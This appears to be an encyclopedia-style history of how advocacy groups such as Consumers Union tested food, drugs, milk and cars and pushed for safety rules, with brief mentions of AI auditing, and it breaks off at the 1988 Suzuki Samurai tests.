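# Product testing by advocacy groups and its influence on safety regulation, from food and cars to AI

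## What advocacy testing is and how a test becomes a rule

Some advocacy groups buy products as any customer would, test them for danger, publish the results and then campaign for safer designs or stricter rules. In the United States the practice dates to the food and drug campaigns of the early 1900s. It later spread to cars, cribs, toys and baby food, and since about 2023 to AI chatbots and the toys that contain them. Recalls and laws have followed some tests, while other tests have led to long disputes over whether they were fair.

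An *advocacy tester* is an organisation that tests products independently of their makers and also campaigns for rules or product changes. The term excludes magazines that only rank washing machines and groups that lobby using other people's data. The best-known example is Consumer Reports, the American non-profit long called Consumers Union. According to its page for donors, *Fighting for Safety, Health, and Fairness*, the organisation spends $33 million a year on testing in 63 laboratories, buys every product it rates, and accepts neither advertising nor free samples. Its staff testified more than 40 times before Congress and state legislatures in 2025.

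### Who pays for the test

Advocacy groups, government laboratories, insurer-funded testers and certifiers (laboratories that makers pay to confirm that a product meets a written standard) all test products, but they have different incentives.

| Tester | Who pays | What a bad result brings | What a good result brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advocacy tester | Members, donors, foundations | Publicity and a case for a rule | Buying advice for members, but little for a campaign |
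| Regulator's laboratory | Taxpayers | Grounds for a recall or a limit; embarrassment if the agency had approved the product | No action to take; blame later if the result was wrong |
| Certifier | The maker | A fee, and perhaps a lost client | A fee and repeat business; a damaged mark if the result was wrong |
| Insurer-funded tester | Insurance companies | Pressure on makers to build products that cost insurers less | A safer product to recommend |

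Only the regulator has legal force, but it does not always do its own testing. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for inspecting AI companies that draws on older industries, describes the European system, in which makers of most goods declare their own compliance based on tests against common standards. Authorities then spot-check the market and can order recalls or fines. Delegation can go too far, as when the US aviation regulator let Boeing certify 96% of the parts of its 737 MAX before two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. Boeing employees were supposed to represent the regulator in that work, but in internal surveys 39% reported undue pressure from management.

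Certification is a large business. UL Solutions (2026), the commercial company that grew out of Underwriters Laboratories, reported revenue of $3.05 billion for 2025 from more than 80,000 customers, and its shares trade on the New York Stock Exchange. Its UL mark goes on 22 billion products a year, by the count that Brundage and colleagues cite. The company names both damage to its reputation and dissatisfied customers as business risks. These can conflict, because a lenient pass pleases the client but can later damage the mark's reputation. CapEdge's *Content analysis* of the company's filings includes another risk, a conflict between certifying products and selling advice. Many clients do want an accurate answer, though. UL Solutions' *Segment Information* says that failure would be very costly for most of the industrial products it tests, so their makers have their own reasons to find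 faults early.

The best evidence on how much it matters who pays for testing comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment run with the environmental regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their emissions. For a random half of the 473 plants in the study, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool and had an independent agency re-measure a random sample of the readings. In the second year they also tied the auditors' pay to accuracy.

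Under the old arrangement, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of the false readings were just below it. Under the new one, false passes fell by 80%, and the plants then cut their emissions. The changes were introduced together, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the re-measuring. Gujarat's auditors were also an extreme case, since many charged less than the readings cost to take, and a certifier with a famous mark has more to lose. Still, the result is evidence against the view that professional standards alone keep a client-paid tester honest.

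Car insurers fund the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which publishes crash-test ratings that score how well a car protects its occupants. According to IIHS's *Membership* page, more than 100 companies contribute in proportion to the premiums they collect. Insurers pay when people get hurt, so they have a financial interest in tests that predict injuries accurately rather than overrate cars. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers fund AI auditors for much the same reason, but concede that there is little evidence on such funding models. IIHS says it does not lobby, so it is a borderline case of an advocacy tester. It publishes research for policymakers and relies on its ratings to influence carmakers.

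Advocacy testers have a bias of their own. Fioretti, Saint-Jean and Smith (2026), in *NGOs Seek Exposure First to Influence Corporate Boardrooms*, studied campaigns against companies, not product tests. Campaigns were five to six times as likely in the week of a company's annual shareholder meeting as in other weeks. Young groups that campaigned on the day of the meeting got more online searches and donations, but they did not change the votes, most of which shareholders had already cast by proxy. Campaigns one to three months earlier raised support for environmental and social proposals by about 8% of the vote. If product testers behave similarly, a new group has good reason to publish an alarming result whether or not anyone can act on it.

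The bias is probably weaker in groups whose members pay for buying advice, because those members also want to know which products passed. A group that only campaigns has less reason to publish a pass, so it is fair to ask how many products it tested and left out. A sloppy test damages the credibility of either kind of group. *Merchants of Doubt*, an economics working paper on corporate lobbying, starts from evidence that industry-backed groups already often try to undermine the credibility of science-based campaigners.

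Buying products at retail also gives Consumer Reports an independence that funding alone does not, because it needs no one's permission to buy them. Third-party evaluation of an AI system (testing by someone other than its developer) often requires the developer's permission, at least when the tester wants access to a model before release or to non-public information. Brundage and colleagues warn that evaluators may feel pressure to soften their findings to keep access to the next model.

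### From a published result to a change

A bad test result doesn't oblige anyone to act. Retailers and manufacturers usually respond fastest because they don't need anyone's approval. Consumer Reports spot-checked 21 bicycle helmets sold online and found that eight lacked the label showing that they met the national safety standard. Shein, Temu and Walmart took down the listings after Consumer Reports contacted the sellers, and eBay removed an identical helmet listed by another seller. Manufacturers may also change a design to avoid a poor rating or to prepare for a rule they expect.

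An agency can order or negotiate a recall, or set a rule that binds every maker. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) set a mandatory standard for infant support cushions, the padded loungers in which babies have suffocated. The standard took effect in May 2025, after Consumer Reports had campaigned for it using its own reporting. For contaminants in food, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can publish an *action level*, the amount at which it may treat the food as adulterated. *Threshold* is a broader term for any level that a tester or regulator treats as the start of concern. A tester may choose a far lower threshold than the agency's, so the same jar of food can meet the agency's threshold but fail the tester's.

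Sometimes no agency has the power to act, so the matter goes to a legislature. When Consumer Reports tested synthetic braiding hair, every sample contained chemicals linked to cancer, and some contained lead or benzene. No federal agency had authority over the product's safety, so the organisation helped draft a bill in Congress that would give the FDA that authority. It also backed a broader bill in New York.

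Advocacy groups can also go to court. According to Duke University Libraries' *Advocacy Outreach*, Consumers Union's advocacy offices brought lawsuits and petitioned agencies from the 1970s on. A published test can also help an injured buyer argue that the maker knew of a danger, though makers also sue the testers.

One route to a rule often makes another easier. Consumer Reports co-sponsored a 2023 California law that banned the food colouring Red Dye No. 3, and gave the FDA a petition with 80,000 signatures. The FDA banned the dye nationally in 2025. A state ban gives manufacturers a reason to reformulate everywhere, so a later national ban costs them less.

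### Judging how much a test changed

Four outcomes show how much influence a test has had: a product changed, an agency acted, a law passed, or injuries fell. They do not always come in that order, and a later one does not guarantee the others. A law can go unenforced, and a manufacturer can quietly redesign a latch and prevent more injuries than a statute would. The purpose of testing is to reduce injuries, but that outcome is the hardest to establish, because injuries depend on sales, habits and medical care as well as design.

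Most claims of influence rest on the fact that a company or regulator acted after a group published its findings. This is weak evidence, because the action may already have been planned. In June 2025, the maker of the Bugaboo Giraffe high chair recalled it one day after Consumer Reports urged the CPSC to act, but 13 people had already reported injuries, and a recall would be hard to arrange in a day. The supermarket chain Kroger announced 15,000 new jobs the day after Consumer Reports reported that the chain's stores overcharged customers by leaving expired sale tags on the shelves, but it seems unlikely that Kroger planned the hiring overnight.

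A rule can follow a test without being influenced by it. A cluster of injuries may prompt both, or the rule may already be in draft when the test appears. Testers may also choose subjects on which officials look ready to act, which is sensible campaigning but makes the tests look more influential than they are. The examples above come from Consumer Reports' own account to its members of what their support achieved, and the organization had every reason to include its successes.

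Evidence that a test led to a change is better when an agency relies on the test in the text of its rule, when company papers show that a redesign began after publication, or when similar untested products stayed the same. The Gujarat experiment provided stronger evidence because Duflo and colleagues randomly chose which plants got the new kind of audit, so the other plants showed what would have happened without it. Nobody randomly assigns advocacy campaigns, so for most of the history we can say only that a test contributed, and how confidently we can say it depends on the documents.

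### What a handful of tests can show

In *Put to the Test*, the sociologists Stark and Marres define a test as an "orchestrated attempt" to reveal properties of a thing that people may not yet know. A test is orchestrated because somebody chooses the items, the conditions and the pass mark, and critics usually attack one of those choices.

*Sampling* is the choice of which items to test and how many. A unit the maker supplies may be better than the ones in the shops, so Consumer Reports sends shoppers to buy the products it tests. A single unit may also be defective, so testing five units from different batches gives more information about the product than testing one unit five times.

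*Repeatability* means that the same test on the same product gives the same result again, ideally when someone else runs it. On the return visits in Gujarat, a second team checked repeatability by measuring the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks. A *test artefact* is a result caused by the test procedure rather than by the product in normal use, such as a toy breaking because the clamp was too tight.

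*Validity* is how well a test result predicts harm in real use. A test can be perfectly repeatable and still have no validity. The helmet check has a mild form of this problem, because a missing label is a warning sign but doesn't show how the helmet performs in a crash. Valid tests also tend to be more expensive. Testing how long a washing machine lasts means loading and running it as a household would, and by the time the results arrive, the model may no longer be on sale.

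*Designing to the test* means improving only what the test measures, as when a car maker strengthens only the corner that hits the barrier. It is an example of Goodhart's law, listed by Brundage and colleagues, the principle that once a measure becomes a target, people work on the measure and neglect what it stood for. The extreme form of designing to the test is a *defeat device*, software that detects an official test and changes the product's behaviour during it.

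Even a well-designed test can miss a danger by chance. If a product fails in 1% of uses and the trials are independent, the chance that it passes 50 trials in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%. Fifty trials would therefore reveal at least one failure only about 39% of the time. It would take about 300 trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a failure.

The same arithmetic shows how little a clean record proves. Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, sets out the method for surgeons who report operations without complications. Take n trials with no failure, and look for the highest failure rate p that would still produce such a run 5% of the time:

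(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is above 30.

This "rule of three" gives the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval. After 50 trials without a failure the upper limit is 6%, and after 300 it is 1%. Eypasch applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations in which no patient had lost a limb or died from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper limits ranged from 0.4% to 12%, depending on the size of the series.

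The bound is a worst case and a poor best guess. In *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, Winkler, Smith and Fryback caution that deliberately pessimistic figures can lead to worse decisions later. If an old crib latch fails in 2% of uses and a new one has passed 50 trials, an official who wrote down 6% for the new latch would keep the old one, though the new one may well be safer. Winkler and colleagues advise starting from whatever else is known about the product and using the trials to adjust that estimate.

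Now suppose that one of the 50 trials fails. Unless the failure was a test artefact, it shows that the product can fail. The failure rate is still very uncertain, with an exact 95% interval from about 1 in 2,000 to just over 1 in 10. That interval also assumes that the trials resemble ordinary use, and a tester looking for danger will often pick the hardest cases on purpose. So a small group with a small budget can prove that a danger exists, but it cannot show that a product is safe or say how many people the danger will affect.

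Laboratory tests can't show how often a product harms people. That usually has to be estimated from injury counts and the number of products in use. The CPSC knew of 79 deaths and 124 injuries linked to infant support cushions between 2010 and 2022, and Consumer Reports cited those figures in support of the new standard. Turning them into a rate would still require knowing how many babies used the cushions.

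## Food, drugs and the first testing organisations, 1902 to 1960

The American practice of campaigning with test results began inside the government. In December 1902 Harvey Wiley, head of the Department of Agriculture's Bureau of Chemistry, started feeding food preservatives to young men to see whether they became ill. Congress had funded the work to learn whether food makers should use preservatives and, if so, which ones and how much. According to *The Early Years*, a history from the oil chemists' professional society, AOCS, Wiley also hoped that proof of harm would win the public and Congress over to a national food law.

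### The poison squad and the 1906 Act

The volunteers, many of them young chemists, worked in teams of 12. In *Only the Brave Dare Eat the Fare*, the FDA historian Junod (2002) describes how they agreed to eat only what the Bureau served, measure even their drinking water and hand over their bodily waste for analysis. The first substance tested was borax, which meat and butter producers had begun using in the 1870s. Distillations magazine quotes the president of a preservative company boasting that everyone "eats embalmed meats, and we know it and we like it". According to American Heritage magazine, six men got a normal ration plus measured doses of boric acid, which left six others for comparison. Doses across the programme ranged from a fifth of a gram to four grams. In *The History of a Crime Against the Food Law*, Wiley (1929) counted seven substances tested by 1907.

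The largest doses made some of the men temporarily ill, but the group finished in fine health, which people later attributed to the regular meals. Ira Remsen, a chemist at Johns Hopkins University, later led attempts to repeat the studies and questioned some of Wiley's conclusions.

The tests could either overstate or understate the danger of a preservative. Four grams may upset a person's stomach when the trace in a slice of buttered bread would not, so the illnesses were weak evidence about ordinary diets. But 12 fit young men did not represent infants or invalids, and were too few to reveal an uncommon harm. If none of 12 people suffers a given injury, the true rate could still be as high as 22%, by the formula behind the rule of three. Wiley justified applying his results to ordinary diets by arguing that if the government let one manufacturer use a preservative, it would have to let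 them all, and nobody could then control how much a person ate in total. This was a reasonable concern, but the tests did not measure how much people would eat in total.

None of this hurt the publicity. A *Washington Post* reporter named the volunteers the "poison squad", and reporters who could not get formal interviews questioned the cook through a basement window. Minstrel shows joked about the men. Junod writes that the Bureau's scientists were amazed when the public, which had ignored draft food bills for nearly two decades, suddenly joined the debate.

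Women's clubs and popular magazines took the cause to Congress, which in 1906 passed the Pure Food and Drugs Act, banning adulterated and misbranded food and drugs from trade between states. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap, 2006) argues that self-interest also played a part. Butter producers wanted rules that would hurt margarine, makers of rival kinds of baking powder and whiskey wanted rules against each other's products, and federal chemists wanted a larger mandate. Through the 1890s and early 1900s, these groups and the reformers could not agree on a bill. In 1905 and 1906, sensational magazine articles and Upton Sinclair's *The Jungle*, a novel about the Chicago meat trade, raised enough public anger to bring a coalition together. Law and Libecap also found little evidence that processed food had been poisoning people on any scale, though much of it was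 mislabelled. The poison squad probably helped make food safety a popular subject, but it did not establish the danger people remember it for.

### Testers paid by advertisers and testers paid by readers

The 1906 Act gave the government no power over cosmetics, medical devices or advertising, so a drug maker could keep making a false claim by moving it from the label to a newspaper. Arthur Kallet, an engineer and the first director of Consumers Union, described these gaps in FDA's *Arthur Kallet Interview* (1968).

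Buyers who wanted independent advice could turn to *Good Housekeeping*. The magazine had run a testing laboratory since 1900, and Wiley joined its staff after he left the government in 1912. But it depended on advertising from the kinds of companies whose goods it tested. In December 1933, with a stronger drug law before Congress, it ran an article suggesting that readers might need a prescription for an aspirin tablet. The writer conceded that "the bill does not say that, but such things are possible". In *The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938*, Cavers, a law professor who had helped to draft the bill, called this an all-too-typical exaggeration. The article shows that the magazine was willing to print the opponents' side of a fight over advertising, but it doesn't show that advertisers influenced the laboratory's results.

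Consumers' Research took its money from subscribers. It grew out of *Your Money's Worth*, a 1927 book by the economist Stuart Chase and F. J. Schlink, who worked on industrial standards. The book argued that everything from refrigerators to loaves of bread involved adulteration, bad workmanship or outright danger, much of which buyers might avoid if they had "the findings of impartial analysis and test" (quoted in the newsletter Tedium, 2018). The Book of the Month Club chose it, and the attention helped Chase and Schlink set up the testing organisation. In 1933 Schlink and Kallet, by then a board member, published *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs*, a best-seller that portrayed the whole American population as test animals for dangerous foods, drugs and cosmetics.

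Schlink was less keen on reform within his own organisation, Consumers' Research. When employees at its New Jersey headquarters tried to form a union in 1935, management fired them and sympathetic colleagues walked out, according to Duke University Libraries' *Early History*. In October strikers and their supporters stoned the buildings. The archive catalogue SNAC records that the founder of the American Civil Liberties Union formed a committee to arbitrate, and that Consumers' Research lost its case before the National Labor Relations Board. In February 1936 a group led by Colston Warne, an Amherst College economist, founded a rival, Consumers Union, which published its first magazine in May.

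The new organisation decided to test only goods it had bought. Its early budget limited it to small, inexpensive items, according to Bily (2022) in *Consumers Union of the United States*. The rule prevented makers from supplying hand-picked units for testing, or from punishing a bad review by withholding the next model.

Refusing advertising protects against a different pressure, the loss of income after an unwelcome result. Press coverage of the 1930s drug bills shows how strong that pressure could be. Cavers found that in five years *The New York Times* seemed to have put the legislation on its front page only once, to report a disturbance in the Senate galleries. He blamed the lack of coverage largely on fears of losing advertising revenue. Publishers had particularly disliked a plan for official quality grades on food, which would have weakened the appeal of advertised brands. Their opposition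 fell sharply once the bills' sponsors dropped the plan.

Neither rule protects readers against bias from the tester's own commitments. Consumers Union reported on labour conditions as well as products, and prominent trade unionists sat on its advisory board. This gave it a reason to favour goods from unionised factories, whatever its purchasing policy.

### Who produced the 1938 Act

Bily writes that *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* and the work of consumer groups influenced Congress to pass the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act of 1938, which replaced the 1906 law. Other accounts attribute the act mainly to the deaths of more than 100 people from a drug called Elixir Sulfanilamide in the autumn of 1937. The documents support a weaker version of each claim.

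The testers' best claim to influence concerns the start of the food and drug law's revision, which Rexford Tugwell, the Assistant Secretary of Agriculture, began in early 1933. According to Cavers, few people had understood the old law's defects until the two books came out, and Tugwell knew both the books and the people who wrote them. In an interview for the FDA, Tugwell said he had evidently called a meeting in New York in the late 1920s, attended by Schlink and Warne among others, and that Consumers' Research seems to have grown out of it.

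After that the testers had less influence, and may have done some damage. Consumers' Research thought the bill too weak. It wanted the government to license manufacturers and to approve every proprietary medicine for safety and effectiveness before sale. Kallet, testifying for the group, began by demanding the removal of the bill's sponsor, Senator Royal Copeland, who was giving radio talks on programmes that advertised Fleischmann's Yeast. Copeland did have a conflict of interest, but Cavers thought that Kallet's detailed criticisms were received badly because he repeated the attack at later hearings. Cavers also thought that the group's talk of "emasculation" made liberal organisations give up on the bill when their support might have prevented worse cuts.

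Cavers had worked on the bill and admitted his bias. Kallet still believed in 1968 that a militant consumer voice had been needed to balance a militant industry. But when the interviewer asked whether his organisations could take credit for any specific provision of the Act, he said no. Asked whether their efforts had at least improved the bill, he replied, "I think so. I'm not even sure of that." Kallet had good reason to claim more, so his answer deserves more weight than later summaries that credit the groups with the law.

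He and Cavers both gave more credit to the national women's organisations, which accepted compromises and kept lobbying through five years of amendments. The FDA supplied them with material. The law barred the agency from spending money to influence Congress, but it could display products that it lacked the power to take off the market. FDA's *Part II*, a page of the agency's own history, lists some of them: a worthless diabetes cure, a radium tonic that slowly killed its users, and an eyelash dye that injured several women's eyes and blinded at least one. A reporter called the exhibit the "American Chamber of Horrors".

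By 1937 the sides had settled most of their arguments, but the bill had stalled. Then the S. E. Massengill Company of Tennessee dissolved sulfanilamide, a useful drug against infections, in diethylene glycol to make a raspberry-flavoured liquid. Ballentine (1981), in *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death*, writes that the company's laboratory checked flavour, appearance and fragrance but not toxicity, which no law required. After doctors in Tulsa reported deaths, the American Medical Association's laboratory identified the solvent as the poison. FDA inspectors then traced 633 shipments across the country, and they and local officials recovered all but about six of the 240 gallons made. The FDA had the legal power to seize the product only because the company had called it an "elixir", which implied alcohol, and it contained none.

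President Roosevelt signed the Act in June 1938, about eight months later. A new section required makers to show the FDA that a new drug was safe before they sold it. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) observes that scholars now routinely explain new regulation by a preceding crisis or scandal, and the timing fits that pattern. Kallet himself thought that after the Elixir deaths Congress would have passed some bill even without the women's groups. But the deaths cannot explain the Act's controls on cosmetics, devices and factories, which reformers had been demanding for years.

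The historian Charles Jackson, who interviewed Kallet, believed that even the new-drug section had a forerunner in an early draft from 1933, and that the drafters removed it when congressmen told them it would not pass. The testers had helped to put the subject on the agenda. Most likely, the Elixir deaths determined when the law passed and made the rejected idea acceptable, while officials and women's organisations kept the rest of the bill intact.

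### Surviving the accusations

Consumers Union was independent of business but still faced opposition from it. Many newspapers and magazines refused to carry its advertisements. Duke University Libraries' *Controversies* relates that former colleagues at Consumers' Research accused Consumers Union of being a communist front. In 1944 the House Un-American Activities Committee put it on a list of subversive organisations.

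The harm from the House committee's listing of Consumers Union came slowly. In 1951 representatives of the Better Business Bureaus drew attention to the listing, and Ohio schools briefly banned *Consumer Reports* from classrooms. University of Illinois Library's *Nothing Could Have Astonished Me More* describes letters that worried librarians sent to the American Library Association. One librarian in Bryan, Texas, had been visited by someone from an "Americanism Committee" who called the magazine a communist front. The association's intellectual freedom committee investigated the charge and found the case weak, with no evidence of subversion. Warne swore an affidavit in 1953 denying communist ties, and in 1954 the House committee took Consumers Union off the list.

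Readers paid for the magazine, which helped because a hostile advertiser had no income to withdraw. The sociologist Hayagreeva Rao offered a less comfortable explanation in a 1998 study of the two rival organisations. AcaWiki's *Caveat emptor*, a summary of the study, quotes him: "the price of viability for the organization was abstinence from advocacy." Consumers' Research had offered impartial testing for individual shoppers, while Consumers Union had tied testing to the labour movement and to social change. Consumers Union became the lasting institution, but over time it loosened its labour ties and essentially adopted its rival's model of a consumer watchdog.

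The contrast is probably too simple. Consumers' Research had also fought for drug legislation, and the media historian Inger Stole, quoted in SourceWatch's *Consumers' Research*, calls it "a radical group before 1935". Consumers Union dropped the advocacy that had little to do with its laboratories, but by the late 1950s it was using its own measurements to tell the government what to do about nuclear fallout.

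### Cigarettes and strontium-90

Early on, the magazine criticised cigarettes even though they were heavily advertised. It called them "deleterious to the human machine" in 1938, and in 1953 it described the link between lung cancer and regular smoking as "very suggestive". According to Duke University Libraries, the Surgeon General did not call smoking a health hazard until four years later. A product laboratory can measure what is in smoke, but establishing the link to cancer takes medical research on smokers. The magazine's main contribution was therefore to pass on a warning that a publisher dependent on tobacco advertising had reason to play down. There is little sign that the warning changed policy at the time.

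The study of radioactive milk was much closer to a modern advocacy test. Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere release strontium-90, which falls onto pasture, passes into milk and lodges in bone, because the body treats it like calcium. The Atomic Energy Commission, which made the weapons, also produced most of the public information about the hazard. Consumer Reports' *The milk all of us drink* (1959) set out to check the official figures and cover cities the government had missed.

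In July and August 1958, shoppers bought milk in 48 American and two Canadian cities. In each city they generally bought a quart from each of four major dairies twice a week for four weeks, or 32 quarts per city and about 1,600 in all. Staff pooled four ounces from every quart into a one-gallon sample for each city. An outside laboratory boiled off the water, burned the residue to ash, separated out the calcium and strontium, and measured the radiation. Consumers Union and the Commission had both supplied data on check samples to show that the laboratory was reliable.

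The American cities averaged 8.0 strontium units (one unit is a trillionth of a curie of strontium-90 per gram of calcium). Los Angeles had the lowest figure, 1.9, and New Orleans the highest, 15.6. The Public Health Service, testing ten cities over about the same period, had an average of 7.6. The two surveys overlapped in seven cities:

| City | Consumers Union, strontium units | Public Health Service, strontium units |
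|---|---|---|
| Chicago | 12.6 | 7.6 |
| St. Louis | 11.1 | 13.4 |
| New York | 10.5 | 6.5 |
| Atlanta | 7.3 | 9.4 |
| Spokane | 6.2 | 5.9 |
| Salt Lake City | 5.2 | 4.4 |
| Austin | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The government's and Consumers Union's averages agree better than their figures for individual cities. The government took its milk on one day a month from a single group of farms in each area, so Consumers Union's pooled samples were probably closer to what people in Chicago or New York were drinking. But one pooled sample from one summer month is a poor basis for ranking cities. In *Strontium Program*, from the Atomic Energy Commission's Health and Safety Laboratory, the figure for Cincinnati rises by about three-quarters between October and November 1958 and falls most of the way back in December. Consumers Union acknowledged that its data had breadth but lacked depth.

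Consumers Union was just as open about how it set its threshold. An international commission had recommended a limit of 100 strontium units in 1955. Consumers Union calculated its own limit from a tolerable lifetime dose for the general public of about 30 rads (a measure of absorbed radiation). Each strontium unit in bone delivers roughly 0.2 rads over 70 years, so the limit comes to 30 ÷ 0.2, or 150 units. The magazine warned that several factors in this calculation were arbitrary, and that the right limit might be anywhere from 30 to 1,500 units. Nobody knew whether any dose was harmless, and the permitted dose for radiation workers had already fallen from 100 rads a year in 1928 to 5 in 1957. Similar doubts about thresholds arose decades later in the disputes over metals in baby food.

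Every city passed under all of these limits. Consumers Union told readers that it would be foolish to stop drinking milk. It asked the Public Health Service to add at least ten of the cities with high readings to its network and to take over judgements about health from the agency that built the bombs. It also argued that if a private group could afford such a survey, governments could too. It wrote that the only real cure was for diplomats to end explosions in the atmosphere.

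Conrad Straub, a government radiation specialist, had told doctors in February 1959 that strontium-90 had never reached harmful levels anywhere in the country, according to the newspaper report *Dangerous Level Never Reached*, held in Papers Past. His measurements were compatible with the magazine's, but he and the magazine disagreed over whether a reading below the limit meant that no one would be hurt. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed in 1963 to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, but the negotiations had begun before the milk report appeared, and the Public Health Service had already doubled its network from five areas to ten. The milk report may have added to public pressure for both, though it is hard to say by how much.

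Consumers Union later found a fault in its own approach, because a city's milk was not a reliable guide to how much strontium-90 its people were taking in. According to the 1959 report, Americans got about 80% of their strontium-90 from milk. For Consumer Reports' *Strontium-90 in the Total Diet*, the organisation collected everything a hungry teenager might eat and drink in 25 cities, and found that milk supplied only slightly more than half. A later Consumers Union paper with the same title, in the journal *Health Physics*, found that the level in the whole diet ranged from 0.94 to 1.74 times the level in local milk.

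## Car safety campaigns and the lawsuits over road tests, 1965 to 2004

Ralph Nader was the lawyer who did most to bring federal safety rules to American cars. His book *Unsafe at Any Speed*, published in November 1965, drew on engineering papers, company documents, lawsuits and the complaints of motoring journalists. He did not test cars himself, but Consumers Union later ran rollover tests, and two carmakers sued it over the results.

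### Nader's book and the 1966 Acts

Carmakers blamed road deaths on careless drivers. Nader replied that many injuries came from the design of the car, and that the companies had put styling ahead of safety. Even when a driver's mistake causes a crash, a rigid steering column can kill a driver who would have survived with a collapsible one. According to *Nader Launches the Consumer Rights Movement* (Lecker, 2021), Nader told a Senate subcommittee that all cars should have seat belts, collapsible steering gear and restraints that worked without any action by the passenger.

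Ralph Nader attacked the Chevrolet Corvair, a rear-engined compact made by General Motors, in the first chapter of *Unsafe at Any Speed*. In more than 100 lawsuits, plaintiffs blamed the rear suspension of the 1960 to 1963 models for drivers losing control. Lawsuits were a useful source for Nader because they could force a company to hand over records that an outsider couldn't get by buying the car. But lawyers pick documents to win a case, and complaints about one car don't show whether its rivals were safer.

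General Motors hired private detectives to look into Nader's personal life. When this came out in early 1966, the company's president apologised to him at a Senate hearing, and the scandal made Nader and the book famous. Later that year Congress passed the Highway Safety Act and the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which let the federal government set design standards for cars. The first standards applied to 1968 models and required collapsible steering columns, anchors for lap and shoulder belts, and recessed instrument panels.

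Lecker attributes the 1966 Acts largely to the book, but others had also been pushing for safer cars. A New York legislative committee recommended factory-fitted seat belts in 1959, but industry lobbyists defeated a bill the next year. Consumers Union reported in 1965 that all 32 cars it tested had developed defects within 5,000 miles. Nader probably did more for the Acts than *100,000,000 Guinea Pigs* did for the 1938 drug law, but it is hard to know how much he would have achieved if General Motors had left him alone.

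### The government tests the Corvair

In September 1970 Nader wrote to the Secretary of Transportation about the early Corvair, hoping for a recall. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which grew out of the 1966 Acts, reviewed General Motors' records. In 1971 its engineers tested a 1963 Corvair in Texas alongside a 1967 Corvair, a Ford Falcon, a Plymouth Valiant, a Volkswagen and a Renault.

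Much of the argument was about steering. Most cars *understeer*: they drift wide as a turn gets harder, so the driver has to turn the wheel further. A car that *oversteers* tightens its own turn, so the driver has to ease off. Engineers measure how hard a car is cornering by its sideways acceleration, in units of gravity (g). NHTSA's *Evaluation of the 1960-1963 Corvair Handling and Stability* (1972) reports that the early Corvair understeered up to about 0.4g, changed to oversteer between 0.4g and 0.5g, and went out of control at about 0.6g, much like other small cars of its time. General Motors research suggested that a surprised driver would not try to corner harder than about 0.3g.

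The engineers fitted each car with outriggers, side supports that touched the ground if the car was about to roll. In one manoeuvre the Volkswagen's outriggers touched three times, and the engineers stopped for fear of wrecking the car. The Renault's touched twice in another manoeuvre, but not when the engineers repeated the run. The Corvair's did not touch in either manoeuvre.

NHTSA had considered having drivers steer each car around a set course, but rejected the idea because the agency could not measure what the driver was doing. It preferred to put every car through a prescribed steering movement and record the response. This made the comparison fairer, but NHTSA admitted that nobody had checked the tests against real driving.

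The agency also used two studies of crashed cars by the Cornell Aeronautical Laboratory. The figures below are adjusted for drivers' ages.

| Cars | Utah study: rolling over did most of the damage | US study: rolled over without an earlier collision |
|---|---|---|
| Volkswagen | 21.4% (with Renault) | 28.0% |
| Renault | 21.4% (with Volkswagen) | 38.6% |
| Corvair | 9.1% | 14.8% |
| Other light American cars | 9.2% | 10.9% |

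NHTSA concluded that the Corvair's rollover rate was comparable with that of other light American cars. The Utah figures support this, but they include only 206 Corvairs, about 21 of which rolled over. The agency described the Corvair's share in the other study as "slightly higher", but it was more than a third higher. Both studies counted only cars that had crashed, so neither could show whether Corvairs crashed more often than other cars.

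NHTSA was more critical of the evidence against the Corvair. General Motors' own test drivers had repeatedly rolled Corvairs while testing suspension changes, and three engineers Nader consulted said they would not have approved the car for production on those results. The agency replied that the drivers had used full throttle and extreme steering, and that one of the test cars had already rolled ten times. It also rejected a Ford film in which a Corvair kept sliding off a track that a Falcon could handle. A Ford executive had put the cornering force at 0.4g, but NHTSA timed the film frame by frame and calculated 0.52g. The film also showed the Corvair's driver turning the wheel further on one curve, for no apparent reason, just as he passed the camera.

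The best criticism of NHTSA's own tests is that it tested every car only with a full load. A Nader associate had asked for full-load tests of the Corvair in addition to tests with lighter loads. Ate Up With Motor's *Reconsidering the 1972 NHTSA Report on the Corvair* calls the government's result "an alibi, but not an acquittal" because the load made a sudden slide less likely. With no load, the Corvair's rear wheels leaned outwards at the top, and in a hard turn the suspension could lever the back of the car upwards until the outside wheel lost its grip. Passengers and luggage pushed the car down and brought the wheels closer to upright. Jerry Titus, a racing driver and journalist, had found in 1960 that less than 200 pounds of sandbags behind the driver cured the sudden slide.

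The loading problem seriously weakens the Texas tests as evidence about a Corvair with one person in it. It doesn't affect the accident records, which came from cars with whatever loads their owners had in them. The evidence as a whole suggests that the early Corvair had a real fault when drivers cornered very hard, but that it was less likely to roll over in a crash than a Volkswagen.

This weakens Nader's most famous example much more than his general argument. A collapsible steering column protects the driver whatever caused the crash. The standards that followed the 1966 Acts were largely about surviving crashes, and in 1972 the government still had no standard for handling.

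### The Suzuki Samurai and the changed course

Consumers Union tested cars against their rivals. Beginning in 1973, its drivers took each car through a 240-foot course marked with cones, swerving into the next lane and back as if to avoid an obstacle. In April 1988 it tested the Suzuki Samurai, a small sport-utility vehicle (SUV), and three competitors at its track.

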